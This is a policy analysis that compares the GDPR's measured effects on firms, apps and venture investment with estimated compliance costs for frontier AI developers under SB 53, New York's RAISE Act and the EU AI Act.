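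Across all sectors, Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR had no significant effect on profits or sales. Among information and communications firms, profits were 2.1 per cent lower where exposure to the GDPR was one standard deviation higher, while sales did not change significantly. *The GDPR effect*, their summary of an earlier version of the research for a wider audience, put the losses at 8 per cent of profits and 2 per cent of sales across the full sample. The published figures replace these, so citing the 8 per cent loss now overstates the findings.

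The firms' profits fell but their sales did not, as would be expected if overhead rose. Their expenses also fit this explanation. "Extra" expenses, an accounting category for items outside normal operations, rose by about a fifth and wage bills by about a tenth, while operating expenses stayed level. Frey and Presidente interpret this as mostly one-off spending on new systems, partly because the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. But their data for 2019 cover only about half as many firms as earlier years, and an effect is easier to miss in a smaller sample.

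Surveys suggest that the costs continue. Martin and von Grafenstein cite figures from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, according to which almost 80 per cent of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR after six years. A third expected the burden to grow, and only 12 per cent expected it to shrink. As an industry association, Bitkom may favour lighter rules, but its surveys are representative of German businesses, and these answers are hard to reconcile with a cost that ended within a year. Whether the cost recurs matters for F, because a small firm can bear a single payment of €100,000 much more easily than the same sum every year.

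The evidence from profits that smaller companies bore the main burden is weaker than Frey and Presidente's abstract implies. They counted a firm as small if it was below the average for its country, and tried three measures of size. By sales, profits fell equally at small and large firms. By number of employees, the fall was about 2 percentage points greater at small firms. By total assets, the fall was statistically significant for small firms but not for large ones, which does not show that the two groups differed. Frey and Presidente also advise caution because the database contains too few small and unproductive firms.

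The mix of countries may also have affected the result. For this comparison, the authors put European firms back into the sample. Measured by number of employees, 40 per cent of European firms were small, against 17 per cent of firms elsewhere, so part of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of being European. Measured by sales, the proportions were almost the same, at 47 per cent in Europe and 44 per cent elsewhere, and the difference between small and large firms disappears.

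In the same accounts, firms in industries that bought more digital products and services from European suppliers also lost profits, by 2.2 per cent for each additional standard deviation of such purchases. Frey and Presidente infer that European technology companies passed on their costs to business customers around the world.

### New products in German firms

A firm that spends more on compliance may have less time and money for developing products. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, looked for this effect in a German survey that follows the same firms over several years. Nearly every German firm has to comply with the GDPR, so they had no exempt group for comparison. Instead, they compared firms whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation, for better or worse, with similar firms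 whose managers said the rules had not. Forty per cent of firms reported an effect, according to *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, a summary by ZEW, the German economic institute that runs the survey.

Up to 2020, the affected firms innovated about as much as before, but the kind of innovation changed. The share of sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9 points. Blind and colleagues think compliance helped firms improve existing products by forcing them to put their data in order, but also used up resources that would have gone into new products.

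Martin and von Grafenstein offer a less favorable reading, in which many of the improvements only made existing products legal. That would explain why even firms that said the GDPR had hindered their innovation sold more incremental products. Under either reading, compliance overhead may have crowded out more ambitious work, but firms may instead have dropped new products because they could no longer use the data. Managers' answers are also an uncertain guide to which firms the law affected, because a manager whose project has failed may blame the GDPR.

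The findings on firm size differ between the two versions of the paper. In the published version, the shift comes mainly from small and young firms, which fits the fixed-cost explanation. But the previous year's working paper, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation in Firms* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), reported that sales of incremental innovations had risen more at larger and older firms. The shift itself is the safer result to rely on because it appears in both versions.

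### Overhead and lost data

James Bessen and colleagues conducted the survey that the Reason Foundation described, in which most AI start-ups had created a new role and deleted data. Most of the start-ups were American. Frey and Presidente note that the survey also found that firms with customers in Europe were significantly more likely to create a position for the GDPR or divert resources to it. That link to European customers makes it more likely that the law was responsible, rather than a general trend toward hiring privacy staff.

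A new role weighs less on a larger firm. One extra employee adds 10 per cent to the staff of a ten-person start-up and 0.1 per cent to that of a company with 1,000 people. Deleted data do not become less important as a firm grows. The Spanish company with the contact database lost 95 per cent of its usable contacts, and a competitor ten times its size would have lost the same proportion if its contacts had responded in the same way. The formula needs another term for this:

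Total cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v + l

Here l is the share of its revenue that a firm loses because it can no longer use some of its data. It depends on how much the firm's products rely on personal data and whether the firm can get permission to use that data. It may be zero for a timber merchant with two employees and substantial for a large advertising company.

A firm's ability to get permission to use personal data depends more on its relationship with its customers than on its size. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known telecom company that had to ask its existing customers for consent again after the GDPR. The proportion who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, but only 4.7 per cent allowed location tracking and only 3.5 per cent allowed the company to share their data with others. An established firm can manage with the data its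 own customers give it. A new firm has few customers and may depend on data collected by others, which people were least willing to allow. This disadvantage is separate from the fixed compliance cost F, so exempting new firms from paperwork would not remove it.

Large organisations also lose the use of data. One Scandinavian medical consortium reported that over three years it spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research, and a major German university hospital shared very little of its clinical data despite political pressure and keen researchers. From cases like these, Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the main obstacles are legal uncertainty and perceived prohibitions, more than a gradual rise in the cost of data.

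Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about what follows from this. Martin, a political scientist, wants the law to restrict data use less, and doubts that easier compliance would achieve much by itself. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, argues that the law already permits much of what organisations avoid, and that the remedy is to clarify it. If von Grafenstein is right, much of the lost data is a consequence of fixed costs, because a reliable legal opinion costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one, and only the large firm can easily afford it. If Martin is right, better legal advice would not bring the data back. The question remains unsettled, and the review found no research that systematically tests which of the GDPR's mechanisms did most to hold back innovation.

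This gap limits every estimate of how the burden varies with firm size. Uneven compliance also limits these estimates, and Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, counts it among the main difficulties in the field. A firm that ignores the GDPR avoids both the overhead and the loss of data. If small firms ignored it more often, the studies understate what full compliance would have cost them.

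### Who gained from complying

Some firms benefited from the work the GDPR forced on them. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss a study of large American financial corporations. Five years after the law took effect, those with more European business had invested more in machine learning and had more AI products that raised revenue. The proposed explanation is that both privacy compliance and AI require a company to know what data it has and keep it in a consistent form. The GDPR pushed these corporations into a reorganisation they would otherwise have put off. The study covers only 11 companies, all rich and sophisticated, so it is weak evidence about the average European firm.

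The law also created a market for compliance software, in which several companies, most of them American, have reached valuations above $1 billion. The review found little sign of two other benefits that supporters had expected. The only study of whether the GDPR increased people's trust found that it did not, and few people use their right to move their data from one service to another.

Where the GDPR brought gains, they probably widened the gap between small and large firms, because reorganising a company's data is largely a fixed cost, while the benefit grows with the amount of usable data. Despite these gains, the review concludes that the GDPR has on balance significantly harmed innovation in Europe. Most of the measured effects are small, but few of the measurements go beyond 2021, and a small effect can add up if it lasts.

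### When another law would have the same effect

Fixed compliance costs would hurt small firms under another law only if that law imposed them on firms whose revenue is small relative to the cost. In the example at the start of this section, a cost of €100,000 was 10 per cent of a firm's €1 million revenue. For a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the fixed cost would have to be $50 million a year to be as heavy a burden. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, so a much smaller cost could burden a start-up as heavily, unless the start-up has investors' money and can afford more than its revenue suggests.

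Demirer and colleagues found higher variable costs at small firms under the GDPR, which requires firms of every size to do similar work on their data. The same pattern could recur under any law that requires a large volume of routine work that big companies can automate, such as answering requests. A law that requires a few long documents a year leaves much less to automate.

Firms lost data under the GDPR, and an AI law could cause a similar loss only if it restricted something their products depend on. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it does not take away any of their training data.

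European technology companies passed GDPR costs on to their business customers. The same could happen under a law that exempts such customers, if it raises their suppliers' costs.

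## What compliance costs a frontier developer

Published estimates of what compliance costs a frontier developer are far below 10 per cent of revenue, which would be $50 million a year at SB 53's threshold. The lowest estimate, which prices the work at a lawyer's wage, is about $28,000 a year, and the highest is about $1.5 million per model. All of them are forecasts made before the rules they cover took effect, and none is based on records of what a company spent on compliance, so the totals depend heavily on their assumptions.

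### An itemised estimate for a European draft

The most detailed estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, an AI policy advocacy group, published it shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act, while urging negotiators to adopt stricter rules for general-purpose models. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding text under discussion, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which applied to developers of any size. It counted only work that developers were not already doing.

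For a model trained with 10^24 operations, internal evaluation would take five extra staff three months. Three would be operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found advertised for such work. Their pay for the three months would total about €362,500. Each tenfold increase in training compute is assumed to make the work last a third longer.

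Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days' work a month, plus a flat €30,000 for support costs, and the developer would assign one and a half people to help them. The monthly part of this comes to about €62,000. A model that failed would need a second evaluation, so the expected cost is:

Outside evaluation = expected number of evaluations × (€30,000 + months × €62,000)

The Future Society put the chance of failure at 10 per cent for a 10^24 model and 90 per cent for a 10^26 model. It assumed an evaluation would take one month for the smaller model and three months for the larger. The formula then gives about €101,000 (1.1 × €92,000) for the smaller model and about €410,000 (1.9 × €216,000) for the larger.

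The Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management, meaning written procedures for ensuring and recording compliance, would cost a flat €360,000 per model. It adapted that figure from the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
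| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of the total | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

From the first column to the last, compute rises a hundredfold and investment 33-fold, but the cost of compliance rises by only 72 per cent. A straight line between the two gives a fixed cost of about €0.8 million plus about 0.03 per cent of investment. On these figures, compliance costs are largely fixed, as the GDPR's overhead is. But much of that result follows from The Future Society's assumptions that documentation costs stay flat and evaluation costs grow slowly. If more capable models need far more testing, the variable cost would be larger.

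A largely fixed compliance cost can still be small relative to the money a developer needs for its model. Even a start-up with only €5 million in revenue, if it trained a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, would need only about €1 million for compliance on top of the €234 million it had already secured for the model.

Some of the assumptions make the compliance estimate too high. Salaries are at San Francisco levels, and a company with several models would probably not need a new quality management system for each one. The percentages, however, may be too low, because The Future Society charged the full purchase price of the hardware to a single model. It put the investment in OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at €457 million and compliance at 0.22 per cent of that. If the same chips had trained five such models, the investment per model would be about €126 million and the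 share about 0.8 per cent. Cheaper chips also raise the share, because they reduce the cost of a given number of operations but not the pay of lawyers and evaluators.

The Future Society described its figures as preliminary and recommended strict rules based on them. Unlike the draft, the final Act requires evaluation and risk mitigation only for models with systemic risk. It also requires incident reports, whose cost the estimate does not include.

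More recent European figures mostly cover other parts of the Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article on the code of practice, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, and then $100,000 a year. These sums are similar to The Future Society's, but the percentage is much higher because an ordinary AI system costs far less to build than a frontier model. The code of practice, which does apply to frontier developers, contains no estimate and says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

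### Hours of work under two American proposals

American estimates of the work needed to comply are in hours. Will Rinehart opposed New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He asked leading language models to read the bill as it stood in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At 2,000 hours per working year, the first-year range is between half a full-time job and one and a half.

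Nobody had yet complied with the law, so a language model had no record of how long compliance takes. It could produce a plausible list of tasks, but the hours it attached to each were guesses. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a document generated by Anthropic's model Claude, is apparently one of the answers Rinehart used, since its upper figure for later years is also 1,600 hours. For those years, the hours it assigns to individual tasks add up to between 800 and 1,115 a year, but it gives the total as 1,200 to 1,600. Its first-year total is also about 200 hours higher than the sum of its tasks.

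The June bill also differs from New York's current law. Claude's list includes 300 to 400 hours in the first year for independent audits, a requirement that New York later dropped and Illinois adopted. It omits the time needed for the quarterly risk summaries and the disclosure statement that the amendments added.

Rinehart had tried the method earlier in the year and reported the results in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He called all such estimates "heroic", offered the models' answers as a check on official figures, and concluded that the official figures were systematically too low. The answers give that conclusion little support for the one rule in his trial aimed at frontier developers. The official figure was 333 hours per company. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, so only Claude's estimate was far above the official figure, and it was about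 four times ChatGPT's.

The US Commerce Department proposed that rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their security, who owned their models' weights, and their safety test results. The department estimated that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, but did not explain how it reached that number. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, so the estimate was never compared with the hours companies actually spent complying.

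The figure of 333 hours is the total of 5,000 hours divided by 15, the largest number of companies the department thought the rule would cover. It is therefore the lowest average per company that these estimates imply, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated it as the most the department expected any company to need. If the total is right and only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours on average.

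Industry associations objected that the total was too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with reports due every quarter. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, made the same objection, citing its members' experience, and warned of a burden on start-ups. That warning is hard to reconcile with the department's finding that virtually every model then in use fell below the threshold. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, gave the most useful reason for doubting the estimate. It said a single report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them for dangerous behaviour and forecast customers' demand, and from the lawyers who support each group.

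None of the three associations supplied its own number, and each represents companies that would prefer to report less often. Rinehart did find one executive's estimate. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. At a lawyer's wage, that is 17 to 24 times the official estimate, but the executive's company was not one of the few that the rule would have covered.

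Official estimates of paperwork are generally unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, they are a reason to distrust the 5,000-hour estimate, but not to assume that the true figure is higher.

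### From hours to a share of revenue

Calculating the cost of Rinehart's highest first-year figure, 2,810 hours, tests how much the uncertainty matters. California's economists used a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers when they assessed the state's privacy rules. At that wage, the hours cost about $283,000. That is 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 5.7 per cent for one with $5 million, but the three state laws do not impose their full duties on the smaller company.

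The wage in The Future Society's calculation is probably too low. Its two researchers earn about €212 an hour if they work 2,000 hours a year, and companies that hire contractors pay more than they would in wages. Rinehart quotes a market rate of $395 an hour for contract software engineers. At that rate the bill would be $1.1 million, still only 0.22 per cent of $500 million.

The Future Society's figure for a 10^26 model is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used, or 0.3 per cent of the same revenue. A company that trained three such models in a year and could reuse none of the work would spend 0.9 per cent. The lowest estimate, 280 hours at the lawyer's wage, is about $28,000. The highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different duties, but none would be a heavy burden for a company above the revenue threshold.

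### What developers were already doing

A law adds to a company's costs only where it requires something the company would not otherwise have done:

Added cost = cost of complying − cost of what the company would have done anyway

The Future Society tried to estimate the added cost, while Rinehart asked for the hours needed to comply. For example, Claude's list for the RAISE bill includes 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol, although several developers already had one.

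CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and two documents without legal force. Those two are the commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a set of rules that Anthropic proposed to legislators. Under all nine, a developer would adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce the risks of its models. CSIS found that bills that went well beyond industry practice failed, while more modest ones became law.

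The main duties in SB 53 resemble promises that leading developers had already made. The clearest additions are quarterly summaries to the state and deadlines for reporting incidents. New York also requires a disclosure statement, and Illinois requires an annual audit. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that it would require few changes from the vast majority of AI companies but would remove the economic incentive to abandon a safety plan. If he is right, the added cost is small for now and would grow if developers came under competitive pressure to cut back on safety.

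A company's commitment is weak evidence of what it does. Companies also have reason to prefer a voluntary practice to the same practice required by law, because they can change or drop the voluntary one. CSIS observes that industry prefers flexible frameworks for this reason. Anthropic's proposal is not an independent record of industry practice, since the company wrote it to influence the laws.

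The added cost also falls unevenly. Suppose two developers each have $600 million in revenue, and one has run a safety programme since 2024 while the other has none. SB 53 requires the second to start work that the first already pays for. The second is probably the newer company, so a survey of added costs would show that the law hurt newcomers more. But the law would have made the two companies' spending more equal, because the second could no longer save money by doing less. Under the GDPR, by contrast, using data cost small firms more than large ones, even after all of them had to comply.

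### What the estimates leave out

The Future Society assigned no cost to security, although the draft it priced required security measures. Protecting a model's weights from a capable thief could cost much more than describing the protection in a document. The law accounts for more of that expense in the EU, which requires the protection itself, than in California, where developers choose their own protections. Developers also have their own reasons to guard weights that are so expensive to create. CSIS was nevertheless surprised that Anthropic's proposal to legislators omitted security measures.

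An hourly wage also understates the cost of taking a specialist away from other work. If only the people who run the tests can explain a dangerous result to a regulator, answering a request within 30 days can delay the next round of testing. That delay may cost the company more than the salaries do. A larger developer can keep separate staff to answer regulators, which gives it some advantage over a company that has just crossed the threshold.

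Legal exposure varies with company size differently in the United States and the EU. The American penalties are fixed sums per violation, so they matter less to a company as it grows. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it falls as a share of turnover only until turnover reaches €500 million. The expected cost also depends on how often regulators impose penalties, and there is hardly any record of enforcement under the new laws.

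Some compliance work overlaps. A developer may have to report the same cybersecurity breach to several states on different deadlines, and the EU's code adds a five-day deadline. The definitions also differ, so a theft of model weights that injures nobody may be reportable in Europe but not in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, calls New York's version "another unique state standard" despite its similarities to California's. SIIA had already asked the Commerce Department to coordinate its reports with the EU's to avoid duplication.

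Adding up separate estimates for each law would still overstate the total, because one framework can satisfy several regulators. According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any of the state laws. A developer that has assessed its models under the EU's rules has already done much of the work California requires.

Compliance would cost much more if states set conflicting rules for the models themselves. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog *Notice & Comment* argues that a company cannot train one frontier model for California and another for the rest of the country, since a second training run is "a billion dollar undertaking". A farmer can afford to build different pig pens for Californian customers. The argument is sound for rules on how a model must behave or what data it may be trained on, but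 SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law contain no such rules. They differ on documents, deadlines and audits, and a developer can comply with all three laws using the same model.

### Early evidence from 2026

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 indicates how a covered developer presents regulation to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company listed catastrophic risks from its own technology beside the usual warnings. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, describe a warning that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and scale faster. Anthropic also warns that future US measures could impose new compliance obligations, limit where it deploys its models and stop it from serving customers linked to China. Companies include such warnings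 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so listing a risk does not show that the company expects it. But the warnings concern lost markets and slower development at least as much as the cost of compliance.

The same filing shows that the estimated costs would matter little to a company like Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A compliance budget of $100 million a year, more than 60 times the highest estimate for one model, would be less than 0.1 per cent of that cash. A developer with revenue just above $500 million has no such reserves, so the evidence from Anthropic is of little use in judging how compliance costs would affect it.

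Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's narrow scope but objects that large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and that the summaries could become a formality. The Commerce Department's proposal would have let a company with no changes send a simple notification instead. A similar option in California would save developers time without withholding any new information from the state.

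How much work SB 53 requires also depends on decisions that California has yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and on government bodies to verify their claims. The choices the report lists as shaping the system for years include how detailed the published frameworks should be and which companies should have to produce them. If the state asks for more detail, every large frontier developer will need more hours to supply it.

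## New firms and venture investment

Estimates of compliance costs cover only existing companies, but a law can also do harm by deterring people from starting new ones. Economists have looked for this harm under the GDPR in the supply of new mobile apps and the flow of venture capital to young European companies.

### Apps on Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main Android app store, from July 2016 to October 2019. The researchers had no full catalogue, so they compiled one by repeatedly collecting the "similar apps" the store suggested, then checked every app once a quarter.

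The number of apps on the store fell by almost a million, or about 32 per cent, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. Exits rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. New app launches were 47.2 per cent lower after the law than before it.

The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3 per cent, so consumers lost little. Janßen and colleagues consider the missing launches more harmful, because developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, which suggests that developers gave up on promising ideas as well as hopeless ones. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps if success were completely unpredictable, and 17.5 per cent if it were slightly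 predictable, as their data suggest.

The study by Janßen and colleagues has no usable comparison group, because the GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store. The rates for developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. Janßen and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign of how far the GDPR reached, but the rates would also be similar if something else had removed the apps.

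Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was itself shrinking its app store by removing copycat apps, outdated apps and apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy. They point out that the store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April, all before the GDPR applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand.

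Some of the evidence from Janßen and colleagues fits both explanations. Apps that asked for access to sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave, and the apps that left had received fewer updates. That pattern would appear whether developers withdrew apps to avoid compliance costs or Google purged them. But the Oxford account also has a gap. Google announced its action on privacy policies in early 2017, and the Oxford researchers place the removals in 2018 mainly because the number of apps fell then, which is the fact they set out to explain.

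The fall in launches is better evidence of the GDPR's effect than the exits are, because launches on Apple's store also fell by half by late 2018, which a purge by Google cannot explain. The Oxford researchers looked only at the total number of apps on Apple's store. Still, the GDPR may not have caused the fall in both stores, since the app market may have been filling up after ten years of growth. Launches on Google Play were even lower in 2020, at about 60,000 a quarter compared with 200,000 before the law, which is consistent with either a lasting legal burden or a mature market.

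Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably kept some apps off the market, but the survey left out developers who had already quit, and its results don't support a loss as large as a third or a half. Martin and von Grafenstein likewise think the Oxford criticisms cast serious doubt on the study. The study also counts apps, which large companies can withdraw as easily as start-ups can, so it offers little direct evidence about which firms lost most.

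### Venture deals in Europe

The venture capital research has a comparison group and identifies the companies affected. Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) compares deals in the EU with deals in the United States and in the rest of the world. It combines two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, for January 2014 to April 2019, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) by INFORMS, which published the study.

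Monthly deals fell by an average of 26.1 per cent relative to the United States and, according to Silicon Continent, by 34.2 per cent relative to the rest of the world. Relative to the United States, early-stage deals fell by 34 per cent, deals for companies up to three years old by 30.3 per cent, and deals for companies that depend heavily on data by about 31 per cent. Deals fell more for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), a summary for competition lawyers, reports that first funding rounds fell by 17.8 per cent.

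Average deal size also fell, by up to 33.8 per cent according to Martin and von Grafenstein. Estimates have changed as the data have grown. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used only four months of data from after the law took effect. It reported 17.6 per cent fewer deals and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, but the published figures replace these estimates.

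The effect was largest in the first six months, and part of it persisted for the next six. The published data end there, so they don't show whether investors came back once they understood the law. Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing in absolute terms until 2021, so the GDPR at most slowed that growth.

Much of the measured fall came from American investors. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared deals by the nationality of the lead investor, who typically puts in the most money and does most of the vetting. European deals led by Americans fell by 20.63 per cent relative to American ventures. Deals led by Europeans fell by 12.98 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

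When American investors move money from Europe to the United States, the comparison counts it twice, as a European loss and an American gain. If Europe has 100 deals and the United States has 200, moving five deals from Europe to the United States lowers the European count by 5 per cent and raises the American count by 2.5 per cent. That produces a gap of 7.5 percentage points, although the total number of deals is unchanged. Jia and colleagues found that American investors made more deals at home after the GDPR took effect. Europe still lost investment, but the 26.1 per cent figure overstates how much the law reduced total investment.

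America may also have pulled ahead for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein cite the American AI boom as an objection to the research on cloud computing, but do not apply it to venture capital. It is relevant there too, because the keywords used to identify data-related ventures in the 2025 paper include "AI". A later revision, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of the problem. It compares the gap between data-heavy and other industries in Europe with the same gap in the United States, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all European start-ups equally. Rounds with American investors and no European participant still fell by 19.2 per cent in the data-heavy industries.

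The comparison would not remove the effect of an AI boom confined to America's data-heavy industries. But a boom builds over time, while the measured effect was strongest in the months just after May 2018. This timing suggests that the GDPR caused at least part of the fall. Martin and von Grafenstein are more cautious, and say the losses would be worrying if confirmed.

### From a compliance cost to a missing company

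Janßen and colleagues describe a developer's decision with a simple rule. Before the GDPR, a developer launches an app if the revenue it expects, r, exceeds the cost of building it, C. The law adds a compliance cost, k, and reduces revenue by d, for example because the app can no longer target its advertisements as precisely. The developer now launches only if:

r − d > C + k

Suppose an app costs €50,000 to build and is expected to earn €60,000. If compliance adds €8,000 in costs and lost advertising cuts revenue by €5,000, the app would cost €58,000 and earn €55,000, so no one would build it. An app expected to earn €200,000 would still be built. If the first app were already on sale, the €50,000 would already be spent, and the owner would keep it going because its €55,000 in revenue exceeds the €8,000 compliance cost. Withdrawing it would make sense only if its revenue fell below €8,000.

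The founder owes the €8,000 before the app has earned anything, so he or she needs investors to advance the money. Those investors face uncertainty as well as the cost. In May 2018 they could not be sure when a company needed consent and when it could rely on another legal basis, because courts had hardly tested the rules. Enforcement also differed between member states. Large platforms such as Google and Facebook, whose rules many start-ups have to follow, announced how they would comply only around the date the law took effect. An investor could pay lawyers to research these questions or accept the risk of guessing wrong.

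The difference between American and European investors is the best evidence that this uncertainty mattered. A start-up's compliance costs are the same whoever leads the deal, so they alone cannot explain why Americans withdrew more. Jia and colleagues also found that deals combining American and European investors became about 37 per cent more likely, mostly with the Americans following a European lead. Investors would do this if they needed a partner who understood the local regulator. Americans may also have withdrawn more because they had better alternatives at home.

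When costs and risks rise, investors drop the projects that were only just worth funding. Nobody can reliably predict at the time of funding which projects will do well, so some of the dropped ones would have succeeded.

### New firms under a threshold law

A new app company that has never trained a frontier model has no obligations under SB 53, so k is zero in the developer's rule. The law also does not restrict the data the app uses or the advertisements it shows, so d is zero too. Investors have little to investigate because the company knows whether it has trained such a model. The company may still pay indirectly if it builds on a large developer's model.

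A new company that wants to train a frontier model would have compliance costs of €1.4 million. But The Future Society estimated the cost of such a model at about €2 billion, and an investor prepared to risk that much will not withdraw over the cost of compliance. The company also has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

American investors also have less opportunity to avoid SB 53 by moving their money than they had with the GDPR. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, they could fund a Boston company with no European customers. SB 53 defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, so a laboratory that offers its models in California gains little by being based in Texas.

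The EU's basic tier for general-purpose models, by contrast, covers models far from the frontier, regardless of their developers' revenue. A small European developer therefore faces costs before it has any revenue, as app developers did under the GDPR.

### Costs that begin with success

Opponents of threshold laws can reasonably reply that investors fund a start-up for what it might become. A cost that begins only when the company succeeds therefore makes it less attractive today, even if the law exempts small companies.

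The GDPR research contains some evidence that app developers and investors reacted before the law applied. App launches began to fall on both stores before then. According to INFORMS, deals for consumer-facing companies also fell significantly between the law's enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018. But Jia, Jin and Wagman describe the effects in that period as considerably smaller overall than those after 2018. Most of the reaction came when the law took effect, even though investors had two years' notice and the law was certain to apply to nearly every company they might fund. A start-up's costs under SB 53 are usually further off, and most start-ups will never face them.

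Discounting shows how much such a cost should matter to an investor who does look ahead:

Expected cost today = p × K / (1 + i)^T

Here p is the probability that the company reaches the threshold, T is the number of years it takes, i is the yearly return the investor requires, and K is the value, at that date, of all compliance costs from then on.

Suppose a start-up has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a large frontier developer in seven years, and its investors require a 20 per cent annual return. Once it becomes one, it pays $1.5 million a year for compliance, about the highest published estimate for one model. If that cost is permanent, its present value on the day it begins is $7.5 million (1.5 ÷ 0.2). Discounting over seven years divides this by 3.58, to about $2.1 million. Multiplying by the 2 per cent chance gives an expected cost today of about $42,000.

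The investor discounts the reward in the same way. If the company would be worth five times its revenue at the threshold, or $2.5 billion, the chance of that reward is worth about $14 million today. The law therefore reduces the project's expected value by 0.3 per cent, and would stop only projects whose expected value exceeded their cost by less than that.

| Yearly compliance cost above the threshold | Expected cost today | Share of the start-up's expected value |
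|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $42,000 | 0.3% |
| $10 million | $279,000 | 2% |
| $50 million | $1.4 million | 10% |

The probability and the delay don't affect the last column, because they reduce the cost and the reward by the same proportion. The better answer to the objection is therefore that compliance is cheap compared with what a successful company is worth. Saying that few start-ups will ever reach the threshold is not enough. The share would be even lower if the start-up could also be worth something without reaching the threshold, for example as a maker of smaller models.

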